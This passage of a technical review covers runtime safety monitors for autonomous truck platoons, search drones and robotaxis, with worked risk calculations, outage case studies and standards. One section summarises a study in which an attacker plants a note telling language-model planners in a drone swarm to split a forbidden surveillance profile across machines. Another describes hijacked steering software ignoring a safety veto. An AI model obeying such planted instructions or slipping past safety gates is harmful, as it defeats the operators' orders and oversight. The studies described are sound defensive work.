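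| S2, warning | Small deviation in distance or sensors | Drive cautiously |
| S3, elevated risk | Unsafe speed or distance | Slow down at once |
| S4, high risk | Several critical problems | Brake hard, use the fallback |
| S5, critical machine-learning failure | Perception is unreliable | Switch to a fallback such as basic adaptive cruise control |

In one case, the classifier misread a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 60 while the vehicle was driving at 40. Without SafeML, the network's most likely state is "fully safe", with a probability of 0.42, because 40 is below the reported limit. With SafeML's flag, S5 becomes the most likely state, at 0.54, although the speed and distance readings look normal.

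The tables in the paper list 16 cases, but they contain only four different results, because the gap and sensor settings never change.

| | Speed within the limit the classifier reported | Speed above it |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | S0 leads, 0.42 | S3 leads, 0.32 |
| SafeML flag | S5 leads, 0.54 | S5 leads, 0.42 |

In the bottom row, where a flagged vehicle is also speeding, the combined probability of the three worst states falls from 0.88 to 0.83. A second warning sign should not lower this probability, so the probability tables probably need work. The 0.54 also comes from those tables, and nobody has compared it with how often such a situation ends badly.

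The flagging rule is unclear too. The formula flags an image if the *smallest* of its three p-values is 0.01 or less, so one unusual colour is enough. The explanation below it first requires all three colours to be unusual, then only one. If familiar images give a p-value below 0.01 in each colour 1% of the time, the one-colour rule would flag between 1% and 3% of them and the three-colour rule at most 1%. For a truck that passes 200 signs a day, the one-colour rule could cause six false alarms a day instead of two. The misread images for which the paper lists p-values were unusual in all three colours, so they can't be used to tell which rule the software follows.

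The larger weakness is that Arshadizadeh and colleagues deliberately looked at signs the classifier had already misread. SafeML flagged six misread signs in their table, but a monitor that flagged every image would have done the same. SafeML also flagged two of the table's four correctly read signs. Four signs are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, which determines whether the monitor is usable. If the classifier misread one sign in 100, and the monitor flagged 90% of misread signs and 5% of the others, only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

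Arshadizadeh and colleagues call such false alarms "non-disruptive", which seems optimistic for a platoon because a follower that drops back opens a gap for other cars. They mention occasional misses by SafeML but do not count them, and they plan tests with several vehicles and real hardware. The study shows that uncertainty about perception can change a platoon's estimate of its own risk, but it is not yet known whether this makes the platoon safer.

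### How dangerous is the situation?

An unfamiliar image poses more risk when a pedestrian is near. ReSonAte, an earlier method developed at Vanderbilt University (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), estimates the rate of accidents from current conditions. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, the moment of lost control in the middle and the consequences on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop one event from leading to the next.

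In their main example, a car drives through a city in the CARLA simulator. The threats are pedestrians crossing and other vehicles in the car's path. The central event is approaching one of them too fast, and the consequence is a collision. A learned controller is the barrier before the central event, and a radar-based emergency brake is the barrier after it. The collision rate is

R = (sum of the threat rates) × P(controller fails) × P(emergency brake fails)

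Suppose the car meets 1.5 threats a minute, the controller fails to handle a tenth of them and the brake fails a fifth of the time. The collision rate R is then 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 collisions a minute. If a blurred camera raises the controller's failure probability to 0.4 and rain raises the brake's to 0.5, R becomes 0.3. The chance of at least one collision in the next minute is 1 − e^(−R), so it rises from 3% to 26%.

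Hartsell and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities by simulating 300 scenarios in which only one threat could occur and recording the conditions and the outcome. If the controller failed in k of n scenes with a blurred camera, the estimated probability of failure with a blurred camera is (k + 1)/(n + 2). During operation, the software uses detectors for blur and blocked lenses, together with an out-of-distribution monitor, to choose which estimates to apply.

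The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently once the listed conditions are known. It therefore accounts for rain, which is on the list, but not for an unlisted common cause of failure, such as a software update that corrupts both the controller and the brake.

Across 608 simulated runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. ReSonAte's changing estimate of the collision rate fitted the collisions much better than a constant rate of 0.829 did (log-likelihood −709.8 against −740.7), even though the constant was calculated from the same runs. ReSonAte overestimated the rate when it predicted more than one collision a minute. Frequent collisions made the estimates easier to test, but the test can't show whether they hold for a car that crashes once in a million hours.

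The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs were far slower. They raised the time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel three metres. Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When one thruster lost power, the estimated chance of collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters.

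ReSonAte takes the frequency of threats largely from past data, whereas SINADRA (Reich and Trapp, 2020) is meant to predict what other road users will do next. A common simple measure of danger is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. It misses the risk from a car in the next lane that is stuck behind a slow lorry, because the car's path doesn't yet cross the platoon's. An experienced driver would still expect the car to pull out. SINADRA expresses this kind of knowledge in a Bayesian network whose inputs include the road layout, weather, traffic rules and the interactions between vehicles. Instead of keeping a worst-case gap all day, the platoon could widen its gap only when the network gives a high chance of a cut-in, say 30% rather than 2%.

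*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers followed up SINADRA. They built a tool, developed a way to learn the prediction networks from data, applied the method to a distributed logistics system, and took first steps towards linking it to a formal description of the operational design domain. The paper gives no error rates for the predictions. A learned prediction network is also another learning-enabled component, with the same problems as the detector it helps to supervise. Schneider and colleagues suggest that safety should ultimately depend on simpler mechanisms.

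Newer work ties the Bayesian network more closely to the hazard analysis. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) consider a car that parks itself while its owner walks away. They start from the hazard that the car fails to detect a pedestrian and trace its causes in a fault tree. They attach measurable conditions to each cause, such as fog, light and the car's speed, and then convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Where two causes must occur together to produce an effect, the network multiplies their probabilities.

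While the car drives, the network takes in the car's readings of the weather, road type and speed, and returns a confidence score for the object detector. The score also reflects the quality of the detector's training data and the detector's own uncertainty, estimated by dropout sampling. Experts fill in the network's initial probability tables, and simulation results can refine them.

The method judges how complete the training data are by the share of images that show relevant scenes, which is a doubtful measure. If 500 of 10,000 images show fog, the share is 5%. Adding 10,000 sunny images would halve it, although the detector would have trained on just as many foggy images as before. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in CARLA while a script changed the weather. They report no false-alarm rate and no reduction in collisions, so the study provides little evidence beyond showing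 that engineers can build such a monitor.

### Do the conditions for cooperation still hold?

A monitor on one truck can't inspect the brakes of a truck from another manufacturer. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let machines exchange this kind of information when they meet. The research institute Fraunhofer IESE has worked on them for more than ten years. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which describes a finished product, a ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each with conditions that other machines or the surroundings must meet. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind the certificate during development, and the machines work out during operation which guarantee they can give.

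Schneider and colleagues use the example of a baler, a machine that presses hay into bales, which a tractor pulls across a field. The baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering, although its maker knows nothing about how the tractor's maker designed them. The industry could agree that the baler's application is responsible for the whole combination. The tractor and any extra sensors first determine their own guarantees, then pass them up to the baler, which determines what it can guarantee for the group. The result might look like this:

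| What the baler receives | What it then permits |
|---|---|
| Strong guarantee against unwanted steering, and a certified position sensor | Automatic driving at up to 12 km/h |
| The same steering guarantee, but no position sensor | Automatic driving at up to 6 km/h |
| No steering guarantee | The driver steers |

The numbers are invented, but the logic is that simple, so engineers can check it with ordinary software methods.

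In a platoon, the certificate could cover braking. If a truck's sensors detect worn tyres, its guaranteed deceleration could drop from 6 to 5 m/s², and the platoon would lengthen the gap. A warning from SafeML could lower a guarantee in the same way. Schneider and colleagues describe how a platoon could increase its minimum distance when perception is highly uncertain.

For this to work, manufacturers need common formats for guarantees, and Schneider and colleagues call the lack of them a significant obstacle. Each machine also needs sensors good enough to detect when its guarantee no longer applies. If nothing measures tyre wear, the certificate stays at 6 even when the tyres are worn. The certificate includes only variants that engineers foresaw, so it doesn't help with unforeseen events such as an overturned trailer. Arshadizadeh and colleagues say they chose a Bayesian network because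 yes-or-no conditions fit poorly with uncertain traffic. The two approaches can be combined, with each machine using probabilities internally and a few fixed guarantees applying between machines.

### Watching the whole group

When a truck's input monitor raises an alarm, the truck can't tell from its own data whether the cause affects the whole group. If only one truck raises an alarm, a dirty lens is a likely cause. If all three do so within a second, fog or a faulty update is more likely. Telling these cases apart requires collecting data from all the trucks by radio, and some of it arrives late or not at all.

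*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) presents a monitor built for cases where each machine's task is permitted but the tasks together break the mission's orders. In the paper, three drones and a ground vehicle are on a surveillance mission, with a language model that plans each machine's tasks. The orders forbid the group to assemble a complete profile of a protected site. An attacker plants a note that tells the planners to divide the work, so one machine records the site's coordinates while the others photograph it, identify its radio equipment and map its access roads.

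Monitoring takes place at three levels. A monitor on each machine checks that machine's own limits, a squad coordinator combines reports from nearby machines, and a mission monitor checks rules for the whole group. Some of the group rules limit a total across all the machines. In one test, each machine could send up to 500 bytes and the group up to 900. Four machines sent 300 bytes each, which was within their individual limits but exceeded the group limit with a total of 1,200.

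The most useful idea is that the mission monitor accounts for missing evidence. Every report is numbered, so a gap in the numbers shows that one was lost. A clock that runs independently of the machines shows when one has stopped sending reports. The monitor returns "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and it must return "unknown" if it has found no violation but some evidence is missing.

Kekatos and colleagues simulated the mission with three violations: the forbidden profile, too much total radio traffic, and an unauthorised entry into a sensitive zone. They ran it under three conditions: no faults, one lost report, and one jammed machine. The table shows how many violations each system detected. A false all-clear is a violation that the system missed without giving any warning.

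| System | No fault | One report lost | One machine jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors on each machine only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor that ignores gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Three-level monitor that tracks gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The new monitor detected no more violations than the central one, but unlike the central one, it did not report the violations it missed as absent. With three other types of group rule added, including a limit on how many drones may be in one zone, the totals were 18, 9 and 0 false all-clears. The new monitor raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that resembled the attacks. It checked a simulated group of 1,000 machines in 1.2 milliseconds.

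How long the monitor waits before declaring a machine silent is a compromise, which Kekatos and colleagues measured over 300 simulated missions with unreliable radio links.

| Silence allowed | False reports of silence per mission | Time to detect jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | about 2.9 | not stated |
| 5 seconds | about 0.5 | about 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 | about 9 seconds |

They prefer five seconds, which suits a mission whose decisions take seconds or minutes. That is far too slow for ENSEMBLE's trucks, which allow only 150 milliseconds of silence. A group therefore needs fast checks between neighbours as well as a slow check on the whole group.

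These were controlled tests in software. Some used a realistic flight simulator and live messaging software, but no real aircraft flew. Kekatos and colleagues say that the results of 0% and 100% don't measure accuracy in the field. The 0% follows almost directly from the design, since the monitor is not allowed to give an all-clear when it detects that evidence is missing. A monitor that always reported "unknown" would also score 0%. On a harmless mission with the same faults, the monitor reported no false violations but did report "unknown". Its value therefore depends on how often real radio links fail, because an operator who sees "unknown" every few minutes may stop looking at the monitor.

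For a search team, the same rule could apply to coverage. If a drone stops reporting, the map should show its strips as unknown until another drone has searched them. This would not catch the drone with a fogged lens, which reports on time and with no gaps that it has searched its strips.

In the main tests, the machines could stop reporting but could not send false reports. Kekatos and colleagues added one small experiment with false reports. The four machines reported a total of 800 bytes of radio traffic, under the limit of 900, when they had sent 1,200. The monitor detected this only because a separate radio receiver measured the traffic. When the researchers jammed the receiver, the verdict went back to "unknown".

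## What can the machines do when the risk rises too high?

After an alarm, a machine's response can range from keeping more distance to stopping or landing. Engineers usually rank the responses by severity so that a team gives up only as much of its task as the danger requires. The table applies such a ranking to the convoy from the hazard analysis, in which three trucks drive 0.3 seconds apart at 80 km/h and only the front truck has a driver.

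| Response | What the platoon does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the gaps or slow down | Followers drop back from 6.7 to 31 metres (1.4 seconds) | Much of the fuel saving from the slipstream; each truck takes up about twice as much road |
| Ignore doubtful shared data | Followers rely on their own radar and cameras | Early notice that a truck ahead is braking |
| Leave the group | One follower continues alone | That truck's permission to drive, if it has no driver |
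| Hand over tasks | A healthy truck takes over a faulty truck's job | Little, but a platoon has few jobs to hand over |
| Stop | Trucks stop in a parking area, on the hard shoulder or in the lane | The delivery, and sometimes a lane of the motorway |

A platoon can't always take these steps one at a time. Without the radio, a change of speed can grow by up to 15% from truck to truck at a gap of 0.3 seconds, so the followers should widen their gaps before they stop using radio data. A follower driving 5 km/h slower than the front truck needs about 18 seconds to drop back 24 metres. The third truck has to drop back twice as far, which takes 35 seconds, and the tenth truck in a longer platoon would need more than two and a half minutes. This is fast enough when rain builds up slowly, but if the radio fails without warning, the followers have to brake harder, which endangers the cars behind them.

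Slowing down helps most when the trucks' brakes differ. With the unequal brakes from the hazard analysis (6 and 5 m/s²), the gap shrinks by 8.2 metres in a stop from 80 km/h but by only 4.6 metres from 60 km/h. A platoon that slows to 60 km/h and keeps its 6.7-metre gap can therefore stop safely if the middle truck reacts almost at once. A 200-kilometre trip takes 50 minutes longer at the lower speed.

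A response can also grow gradually. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software for a single car that calculates a risk score from three signs: a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar data. Above a threshold, it mixes the learned controller's command a with a more cautious command ã:

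u = (1 − α) a + α ã

The share α rises with the score, and a person can override the result. In simulation, the car completed 85% of its trips in normal conditions, 80% when an attacker faked lidar obstacles, and 68% when an attacker altered its steering and acceleration commands.

Mixing the learned controller's command with the cautious one is risky when they disagree about direction. If the learned controller swerves left around an obstacle and the cautious command swerves right, the average is straight ahead. The method mostly avoids this because it uses cautious commands such as a speed cap or extra braking. The risk score also seems too low. Wasif and colleagues write that one strong sign is enough to raise it, but the weights on the three signs add up to one. With equal weights, an imminent collision alone would give a score of only 0.33, and all three signs at their maximum would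 give 0.70.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The software that caused a danger may also choose the response to it. Runtime assurance addresses this problem by handing control to a simpler, verified component when the system nears its safety limits. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. In Simplex, a monitor switches between an unverified controller, often a learned one, that drives most of the time and a verified backup simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically.

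The switching condition is the core of the design. At every cycle, the monitor calculates whether the verified controller could still prevent a collision if it took over one cycle later. For a truck that follows another, the monitor can switch when

g − v(τ + T) − (v²/2) × (1/a₂ − 1/a₁) < m

The left side is the hazard analysis's formula for the remaining gap, with the cycle length T added to the braking delay τ. The right side, m, is a safety margin. With equal brakes and values of 0.1 seconds for τ and T, the truck at 80 km/h uses up 4.4 metres of the gap. If the learned controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during the last cycle, the truck needs another 0.4 metres. A gap of 6.7 metres is enough, with about 1.8 metres to spare. If the brakes differ as in the earlier example, the truck uses up more than 12 metres, so the verified controller would take over at once and keep control while the gap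 stayed short.

The safety argument covers only the monitor, the verified controller and the switch, so the manufacturer can retrain the learned controller without proving anything about the new version. A monitor that switches too readily reduces performance, because it makes the truck drive more cautiously than necessary.

The condition also assumes that the monitor receives an accurate measurement of the gap. If a learned detector measures the gap and misses a motorcycle that has cut in, the monitor registers a safe distance and does nothing.

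### When may a monitor use learned outputs?

Perception Simplex, an extension of the design, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. This detector uses lidar and ordinary geometry, and engineers can prove that it finds any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the detector would be certain to find an object 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² could then safely drive at up to 72 km/h. For an object 0.5 metres tall, the guarantee would start at 30 metres and the safe speed would fall to 54 km/h.

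This monitor can only respond by stopping the car, and it treats every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's path, so a van parked in the next lane can bring the car to a full stop. A learned lane detector could prevent that, but its outputs can't be verified, so certification standards keep them out of the safety layer. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a monitor can use such outputs without losing its guarantee.

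They draw the car's software as a diagram in which arrows show which function depends on which. The monitor guards one function, the learned obstacle detector. Whether it may use another learned output depends on where that output lies in the diagram:

- If no chain of arrows connects the two functions in either direction, the monitor may use the output. Lane detection meets this condition.
- If the obstacle detector depends on the other function, the monitor may not use it. For example, a faulty image-cleaning step could blind the detector and the monitor together.
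- If the other function depends on the obstacle detector, as a planner does, using it would create a loop. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case and leave the analysis to future work.

They prove that, under the first condition, a fault in the obstacle detector alone still can't cause a failure, but the proof doesn't cover simultaneous faults in both functions. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault directly causes a failure, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the monitor. The table gives the probability of failure when both functions are faulty, using invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 for f₁, f₂ and f₃.

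| Design | Probability of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.55 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.19 |

Faulty lane detection can cause failures in Synergistic Simplex that would not occur in Perception Simplex. This follows from the formulas of Bansal and colleagues, although they write that it introduces no new failure modes. For example, if the learned detector misses a stopped van and the lane detector wrongly places the van in the next lane, Perception Simplex brakes, but Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle.

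How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. "Independent" in the proof means only that neither function uses the other's output, so their errors may still be related. In the test car, one end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so fog or a bad update could easily degrade both. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover joint failures, which may be common.

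When the monitor rejects a command, it also sends the learned planner the constraint that the command broke and requests a new one. If the new command passes the check, the car executes it; otherwise, the monitor applies the brakes. This is safe as long as the check never passes an unsafe command, the car starts in a safe state, and a verified action that keeps it safe is always available.

The researchers ran each design ten times in each simulated scenario. They made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands from a run without one. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed every time with the learned software alone and stopped every time with either Simplex design. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished the route once in ten runs and Synergistic Simplex seven times, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. In a separate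 simulator, the link back to the planner let a car steer around an obstacle and finish in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined both links in one car.

The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It wouldn't suit a platoon with gaps as short as 0.3 seconds. A truck needs about 60 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so a monitor that treats the truck ahead as stationary would require a gap that long, nine times the distance the truck covers in 0.3 seconds.

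### Filters that adjust commands

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A control barrier function instead lets a filter correct the learned command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Engineers define a number h that is zero or more while the machine is safe, and the filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. Of the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned command.

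For a truck that must keep a time gap of at least 1.2 seconds, h is the gap minus 1.2 times the speed, and the filter allows an acceleration of at most

a ≤ (speed of truck ahead − own speed + γh) / 1.2

If a truck is travelling at 22 m/s, 30 metres behind one at 20 m/s, and γ is 0.5 per second, then h is 3.6 and the highest permitted acceleration is about −0.17 m/s². If the learned controller commands 0.5 m/s², the filter lowers it to −0.17 m/s², but it leaves a command of −1 m/s² unchanged.

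If the truck ahead were moving at only 10 m/s, the filter would require a deceleration of 8.5 m/s², but the following truck can brake at only 5 m/s². No command would then meet the condition, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Designers therefore have to build the braking limit into h from the start, which gives a condition much like the Simplex switching condition.

With several machines, each pair has its own condition. For two drones at distance d that must stay at least 5 metres apart, h can be d² − 25. At 10 metres, with γ = 1 per second, they may approach each other at no more than 3.75 m/s. If each drone contributes at most half of that, about 1.9 m/s, neither needs to know the other's plan. But a drone that exceeds its half puts both at risk. Two drones that meet head-on may slow down until they hover 5 metres apart, safe but stuck. The filter also relies on the positions it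 receives, so it can't protect a drone from an obstacle that a learned detector missed.

The filter's placement matters as much as its formula. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle whose safety board blocks a command when an obstacle is too close, the vehicle tilts too far or the battery is low. At first, each vehicle's steering software also applied the board's veto. When a simulated attacker took over that software, it ignored the veto, and the board prevented no collisions. The researchers then put a separate gate between the steering software and the autopilot, which prevented every collision that the injected faults would have caused.

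The board's default limit of 1.5 metres was too short for the drones, because a drone at 5 m/s needs about 4 metres to stop. The new limit blocks commands below 10 metres and releases the drone above 12 metres, and the gap keeps the board from switching back and forth at the boundary. The board is meant to be built from analogue circuits that an attacker can't reprogram, but the simulation modelled it in software. The simulation therefore supports the placement of the gate but can't show that the circuits would work.

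### A monitor for a team of search drones

A search team can give a faulty member's work to the others, which a platoon mostly can't do. Giacomossi and colleagues designed an architecture for this, based on their hazard assessment. They allow at most one uncontrolled crash of a single drone per 10 million flight hours and one collision of several drones per billion.

Each drone carries a safety monitor that runs on separate hardware and has its own wiring to the flight computers. The monitor summarizes the drone's condition in a "health vector" with three entries, each nominal, degraded or failed.

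| Entry | Warning sign | New state | Response that the monitor enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed differs from its command, or battery voltage is too low | Degraded | Speed limit |
| Navigation | Satellite positioning is too imprecise | Failed | Land |
| Communication | The team's regular signal stops, or the radio is too weak | Failed | Return to base |

The drone broadcasts the vector, and the others redistribute the work by bidding. A drone's bid for a task is its weighted distance from the task plus a penalty. The penalty is zero for a healthy drone. For a degraded drone, it is infinite if the task needs agility and moderate if the task is to act as a radio relay. If a drone with a weak motor is 50 metres from an unsearched strip and a healthy one is 400 metres away, the healthy one gets the strip, and the weak one can hover and pass on messages.

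In the worked example, a motor on a six-rotor drone loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and limits the drone within 100. The others know after 200 milliseconds and have divided up its area after 500. The limit of 100 milliseconds comes from the time the drone takes to tilt 30 degrees, beyond which it may not recover:

τ = √(2 × tilt / angular acceleration)

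The example drone weighs 10 kilograms and has arms half a metre long and a worst-case thrust imbalance of 60 newtons. This gives an angular acceleration of 120 radians per second squared and a τ of 93 milliseconds. Giacomossi and colleagues state a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and say it supports the 100-millisecond target, but that target is slightly too slow for their own worst case. An imbalance 40% as large would leave about 148 milliseconds.

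The other central number is the monitor's coverage C, the share of dangerous faults it catches. If the flight computer fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor's own hardware once in 100 million, then

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

which requires C > 0.9991. The monitor may miss at most 9 dangerous faults in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to inject about 3,300 independent faults without a single miss to support this figure at 95% confidence. A flight computer ten times as reliable would lower the requirement to 0.991.

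Several steps in Giacomossi and colleagues' argument need correcting. After a first fault, the drone may take ten minutes to fly home, and they put the chance of a second failure in that time at 1.7 in 100,000. That is 170 times higher than the target of 1 in 10 million, though they call it lower. Their conclusion still holds, because a second failure matters only after a first one, and multiplying by a first-fault rate of 1 in 10,000 hours gives about 1.7 in a billion per hour. Another problem is harder to fix. For the chance that corrupted path data causes a collision between drones, they use the limit for a single crash, although their own limit for collisions is 100 times stricter.

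The weakest assumption is that the two navigation channels fail independently. Each fails about once in 10,000 hours, so if the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the target rate. In the beta-factor model, the joint rate is roughly β × 10⁻⁴ per hour, where β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. The design therefore misses its target if β exceeds about 0.001, and at β = 0.01 the joint rate is ten times too high. Both channels run the same navigation software, so a single programming error could push β above 0.001. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem between the monitor and the mission computer, which might share power or clock lines.

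Even a perfect monitor would leave the learned parts largely unchecked, because it looks at motors, battery, positioning and radio. A drone with a fogged lens would report three normal entries while it overlooked the missing person. Nobody has yet built or flown the architecture, and its duplicated hardware suits only drones heavier than about 10 kilograms.

### When the safe response is dangerous

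In that design, a drone that loses contact with the team flies home. If the drones depend on one ground relay for contact and it fails, they could all fly home at once. Giacomossi and colleagues assign each drone its own altitude so that they don't collide on the way, but the search for the missing person would stop even though each drone had responded correctly.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, then waits for an answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" of requests caused a backlog.

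Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | First signals go dark; cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalls |

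Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and somebody had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials counted more than 60 cars that people had to move. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cars stuck in intersections. These are probably the cars that people had to retrieve, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593, but Waymo's count includes cars parked out of traffic.

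CBS News also reports that the cars lost their link when the 5G network failed, but Waymo's filing attributes the waits to the surge in requests. The cause matters because more staff would help with a surge but not with a network failure.

Waiting at a dark junction is cautious for a single car, but when hundreds of cars do it in the same evening, they block streets that emergency crews need. At 17:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a report on the mayor's messages. Waymo suspended rides nine minutes later.

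Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. These changes should prevent the same backlog, though the second makes every car in the region depend on one marking. Waymo has still had other kinds of trouble. Its cars contributed to gridlock again during the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and Lurie wrote that the manual overrides for emergency crews reportedly failed to work as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

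Stopping was more dangerous in Wuhan, where more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic at about 21:00 on 31 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with cars passing on both sides, and that their passengers were afraid to get out. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot, and that several rear-end collisions followed. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu hadn't published the cause by September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

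If that account is right, the cars treated a lost connection as a reason to stop at once, although their sensors and brakes were working. A better fallback would let a car with working sensors drive itself to the next exit or hard shoulder, but that takes more capable software in the mode that engineers want to keep simple. A controller that can only brake is easy to verify, but on an elevated road at night it can work correctly and still leave a stationary car in front of fast traffic.

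### One person and many machines

The cars in San Francisco were waiting for remote workers, who advise the cars but do not steer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is one worker for about every 43 cars.

Whether 43 cars are too many for one worker depends on how often each car asks and how long an answer takes. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one worker can serve 43 cars as long as each asks no more than about once every 21 minutes. One event can make many cars ask at once, however, which an average does not show. Suppose all 70 workers dealt only with the 829 cars in the blackout. If each car asked after every 20 minutes of driving, about 20 workers would be busy. If each asked after every three minutes, the workers could not keep up, and the average time to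 an answer would grow from 30 seconds to almost three minutes. The numbers of cars and workers are real and the other figures are assumed, but the calculation shows how staffing that looks ample on a normal day can become inadequate within minutes.

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports her proposal and the engineer Philip Koopman's demand that companies prove they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could damage roads, cut the network and keep remote workers from their desks all at once.

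More staff would not remove human error. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven US operators and found that each sets its own limit for the delay between car and remote worker. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. Borghoff and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI outputs from faulty ones, and a worker with a long queue of waiting cars is under that pressure.

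Designers can also limit how long an approval lasts. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, a mission starts only after a person approves it, and the approval expires after 15 seconds. In 60 test runs with conflicting, outdated or unapproved evidence, the software released no mission. A supervisor who had to keep ten vehicles continuously approved would need to renew 40 approvals a minute, which leaves 1.5 seconds to consider each one. A longer expiry time would reduce the work, but the vehicles would then act on older judgements.

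## Which standards and regulations apply to road vehicles and drones?

In the EU, a company that wants one pilot to supervise several drones has to write the ratio on its application form, such as 1:5 for one pilot and five drones. The number of drones per pilot should not exceed the limit in the drone's flight manual, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). US federal law sets no such ratio for the remote workers who advise robotaxis.

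Regulation (EU) 2019/947 is binding law and requires drone operators to assess the risk of a flight. EASA's guidance recommends a method, and an operator who uses another must show that it satisfies the same article of the regulation. Standards from bodies such as ISO and ASTM are voluntary, but a regulator may accept them as evidence of compliance, and a buyer can write them into a contract.

### Road vehicles: faults, limits and learned parts

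Suppose a truck hits a trailer. ISO 26262, the standard on faults, applies if the truck's radar chip had failed. ISO 21448, which covers the limits of a working function, applies if the camera worked but couldn't pick out a white trailer against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence, gives the most specific advice if the developers had trained the detector without any overturned trailers. The documents overlap, because missing training data is also one reason a working detector has limits.

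The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, is still current, and ISO is preparing a third. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the rating determines how strict their development methods must be. For software, these methods include tracing each requirement to the code and measuring how much of the code the tests run. A single test image runs nearly all of a neural network's code, so the network scores well on that measure whatever it has learned. The standard has no method designed for learned components. It also defines the object of analysis as a system that carries out a vehicle-level function, so it treats a platoon as one truck's platooning function.

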